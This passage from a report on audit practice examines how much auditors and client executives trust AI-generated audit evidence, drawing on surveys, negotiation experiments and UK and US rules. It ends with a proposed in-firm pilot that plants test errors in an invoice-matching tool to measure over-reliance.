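Auditors' access to AI has grown a great deal since then. KPMG says it scores transactions with machine learning and has built a generative AI assistant into the audit platform that 90,000 of its auditors use. But auditors who have an assistant don't necessarily rely on it for evidence. In a Gartner (2026) webinar poll of 743 audit professionals, 93% reported some use of AI, but only 30% used it for audit testing. The poll covered internal audit, in which auditors examine the organization they work for, so the percentages may not apply to engagement teams. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, describes a similar pattern in audits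 of US public companies, where auditors mostly use generative AI to draft memos, summarize accounting policies and help with research. A senior may therefore use a chatbot every day without ever having received an AI estimate of a loan-loss allowance.

Nobody appears to have rerun the Heartland experiment with seniors who regularly use AI. The more recent Dutch experiments found that experienced auditors still discounted AI-based advice in some conditions. Attitude surveys don't settle the matter because their results differ so much. In the Caseware survey, 88% of auditors said AI tools risk undermining professional judgment, compared with 36% of decision-makers in a multi-country survey reported by IT Brief New Zealand. In the multi-country survey, 64% said auditors should always validate the AI outputs they rely on for professional conclusions, but actual checking could be more or less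 common.

The evidence that aversion has turned into over-reliance is just as weak. According to CalCPA, US inspectors have criticized firms that used AI to find unusual journal entries without documenting how they had calibrated the tool or evaluated its false positives. The missing documentation could mean that the team accepted the results uncritically, or that it checked them properly but didn't record the checks.

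Auditors who use AI daily for routine work will probably become less wary of it for that work, and some will stop checking its output. They may discount AI's complex estimates for longer, since few of them have seen it produce any. An exercise or message that raises trust in AI generally would then do the most harm where auditors already trust it, so a firm should find out whether its own auditors rely on AI too much or too little before choosing a remedy.

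### When the client pushes back

An adjustment affects the accounts only if the client agrees to book it. The seniors in the Heartland experiment expected managers to be harder to convince with AI evidence. Two experiments with financial executives suggest that whether this is true depends on the circumstances.

The first is the patent experiment, in which managers at companies that used AI conceded more when the auditor's evidence also came from AI. *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) reports a difference of $1,045,391 in the patent's value. Of the 115 executives who took part, 62% were chief executives, finance chiefs or controllers.

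This result does not show an effect of experience with AI. The researchers assigned the company's use of AI as part of the story, so the executives' own backgrounds should have been similar in every group. A manager who has just defended an AI valuation may find it hard to dismiss the auditor's figure on the grounds that AI produced it. Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie's *How Do Financial Executives Respond to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that, in a survey from the same project, managers viewed their own companies' use of AI fairly positively but seemed uncertain about their auditors' use of it.

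In *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations*, Godewatta, Phang and colleagues at Monash University (2025) tested whether it matters if an adjustment surprises the client. They asked 100 US financial executives to act as the finance chief of an energy company whose auditor wanted to reduce a patent's value by $8 million. Earlier discussions had led half of the executives to expect an adjustment of $7 million to $9 million, and the other half to expect $3 million to $5 million. The executives then stated their opening offer, the adjustment they would aim for, and the most they would accept.

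| Expected adjustment | Source of auditor's evidence | Opening offer | Goal | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7–9 million | AI system | $4.95 million | $6.06 million | $6.71 million |
| $7–9 million | Human specialists | $3.30 million | $4.50 million | $5.85 million |
| $3–5 million | AI system | $3.68 million | $4.53 million | $5.20 million |
| $3–5 million | Human specialists | $4.34 million | $5.19 million | $6.02 million |

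Executives planned to concede more to AI evidence on all three measures when the adjustment was in the expected range. When the adjustment was larger than expected, they planned to concede less to AI and rated it less credible. One executive wrote that "AI valuation is not a proven method".

The advantage for AI in the first case is statistically clearer than the disadvantage in the second, where the one-tailed p-values were 0.13 for the opening offer, 0.06 for the goal and 0.02 for the limit. Only 73 of the 100 executives correctly identified the source of the auditor's evidence, although the results were similar without the other 27. Executives facing human specialists planned to concede more when the adjustment surprised them than when they had expected it, the opposite of what one would predict. With about 25 people in each group, chance may have lowered the averages for human evidence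 in the expected range and so exaggerated the advantage for AI.

Auditors could respond by telling the client early how large the adjustment is likely to be. This would probably make an AI system's figure easier to defend whether it was sound or faulty, since the executives had no way of knowing whether $8 million was right.

A rough calculation suggests that the auditor's discount may matter more than the client's. Executives who expected the Monash adjustment aimed to accept 76% of it when the evidence came from AI and 56% when it came from people. Applying these shares to the Heartland seniors' average adjustments for a structured client process ($11.20 million with AI and $19.81 million with human specialists) gives about $8.5 million and $11.2 million. The AI evidence would therefore lead to a smaller correction even with a client who was more receptive to it. This is only an illustration,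 because the two cases differ and clients might accept a larger share of a smaller request.

Clients' general enthusiasm for technology is a poor guide to how they will negotiate. In a survey reported in Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026), half of finance leaders said AI had improved their latest audit. In a survey by the audit firm BDO, described in the Journal of Accountancy, 34% said they would consider changing auditors if theirs made limited use of advanced technology. Neither figure shows how they would react to an AI system that reduced their profits by $8 million.

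### What the rules leave room for

Auditing rules limit which interventions a firm can use. Under the FRC's 2025 guidance, a UK team's file would typically include a short description of the AI tool, its version, the data the team entered and why using it was appropriate. The firm keeps most details of the tool's development and testing centrally, along with an account of how it made the tool "appropriately explainable". The guidance isn't binding, but a UK firm would find it hard to justify giving auditors no explanation, even to test whether they do better without one. It could still compare different kinds of explanation. The FRC also wants documentation to be proportionate, because too much takes time from more useful work. That counts against requiring a written reason for every output.

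In the US, new rules on technology-assisted analysis apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to the PCAOB. The rules do not specifically address AI or how firms evaluate their tools (Federal Register, 2024). But according to CalCPA's summary, auditors who use such analysis to test individual items must investigate the items it identifies. To save time, a firm therefore has to make the tool's criteria more precise before auditors receive the list, rather than teach them to skip flags that usually prove false.

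### A trial inside a firm

A firm could test an intervention on its own teams, and regulators have some reason to welcome such tests. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025) reports that the PCAOB's technology working group urged the regulator to support field tests of AI. The main difficulty is that researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, but nobody wants to plant errors in a live audit.

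Researchers could plant errors in a tool's output during a pilot. According to the FRC's 2026 guidance, firms may release a tool to a few teams before fully certifying it, and those teams often also carry out the alternative procedures in full. When they do, a planted error can't determine the audit opinion. Staff who aren't using the tool would have to carry out those procedures and withhold their results until the tool's users had recorded their decisions.

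A suitable tool would compare invoices with ledger entries and report each pair as a match or a mismatch. Trial staff could add altered copies of invoices to the pilot version and control what the tool reports about them.

| Planted item (10 of each per team) | Tool's report | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Altered invoice | Mismatch | Accept |
| Altered invoice | Match | Reject |
| Unaltered invoice | Mismatch | Reject |

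Half the teams would use the current screen. The other half would also see the relevant line of the invoice next to the ledger entry, an explanation they could check at a glance. The firm should assign screens to whole teams rather than individual auditors, because colleagues talk and review each other's work. Teams led by the same partner should all get the same screen.

All teams would know that the pilot contained test items, but not which ones. This would make everyone more alert than usual, so the pilot would probably understate everyday over-reliance. The comparison between screens would still be fair. If an auditor decided to ask the client about a test item, the software would first reveal that it was a test. Pilot staff would remove the remaining test items after the manager's review and before the partner relied on the work.

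For each type of item, the firm would record how often staff accepted the tool's report, how often the manager upheld it on review, and how long each person took. The new screen would improve reliance if teams accepted fewer false matches and false mismatches without rejecting more true mismatches. If acceptance of all three rose or fell together, the screen would only have changed how much teams trusted the tool.

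The number of teams matters more than the number of planted items, because members of a team tend to make similar decisions. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of decisions by:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of decisions per team, and *r* is how alike decisions within a team are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose *r* is 0.2 and the firm wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 25% in the share of false matches that teams accept. With 10 false matches per team, it would need about 84 teams. With 20, it would still need about 72, and that many errors might make teams suspicious of the tool.

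A firm can use review time to judge whether an improvement is worthwhile. If the new screen added 30 seconds to each of 400 outputs, a team would spend 3.3 more hours on review. If the tool normally let through eight real errors per audit, the team would catch 1.2 more of them with the same fall in acceptance, or one for about every 2.8 extra hours. The firm could compare that with the time it takes to find errors in other ways.

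This design doesn't suit complex estimates, which may have no single right answer. For those, the firm could give teams copies of a completed audit file and run its system with an outdated property index for half the teams. The trial staff would know that those teams had a faulty estimate even if nobody knew what the allowance should have been.
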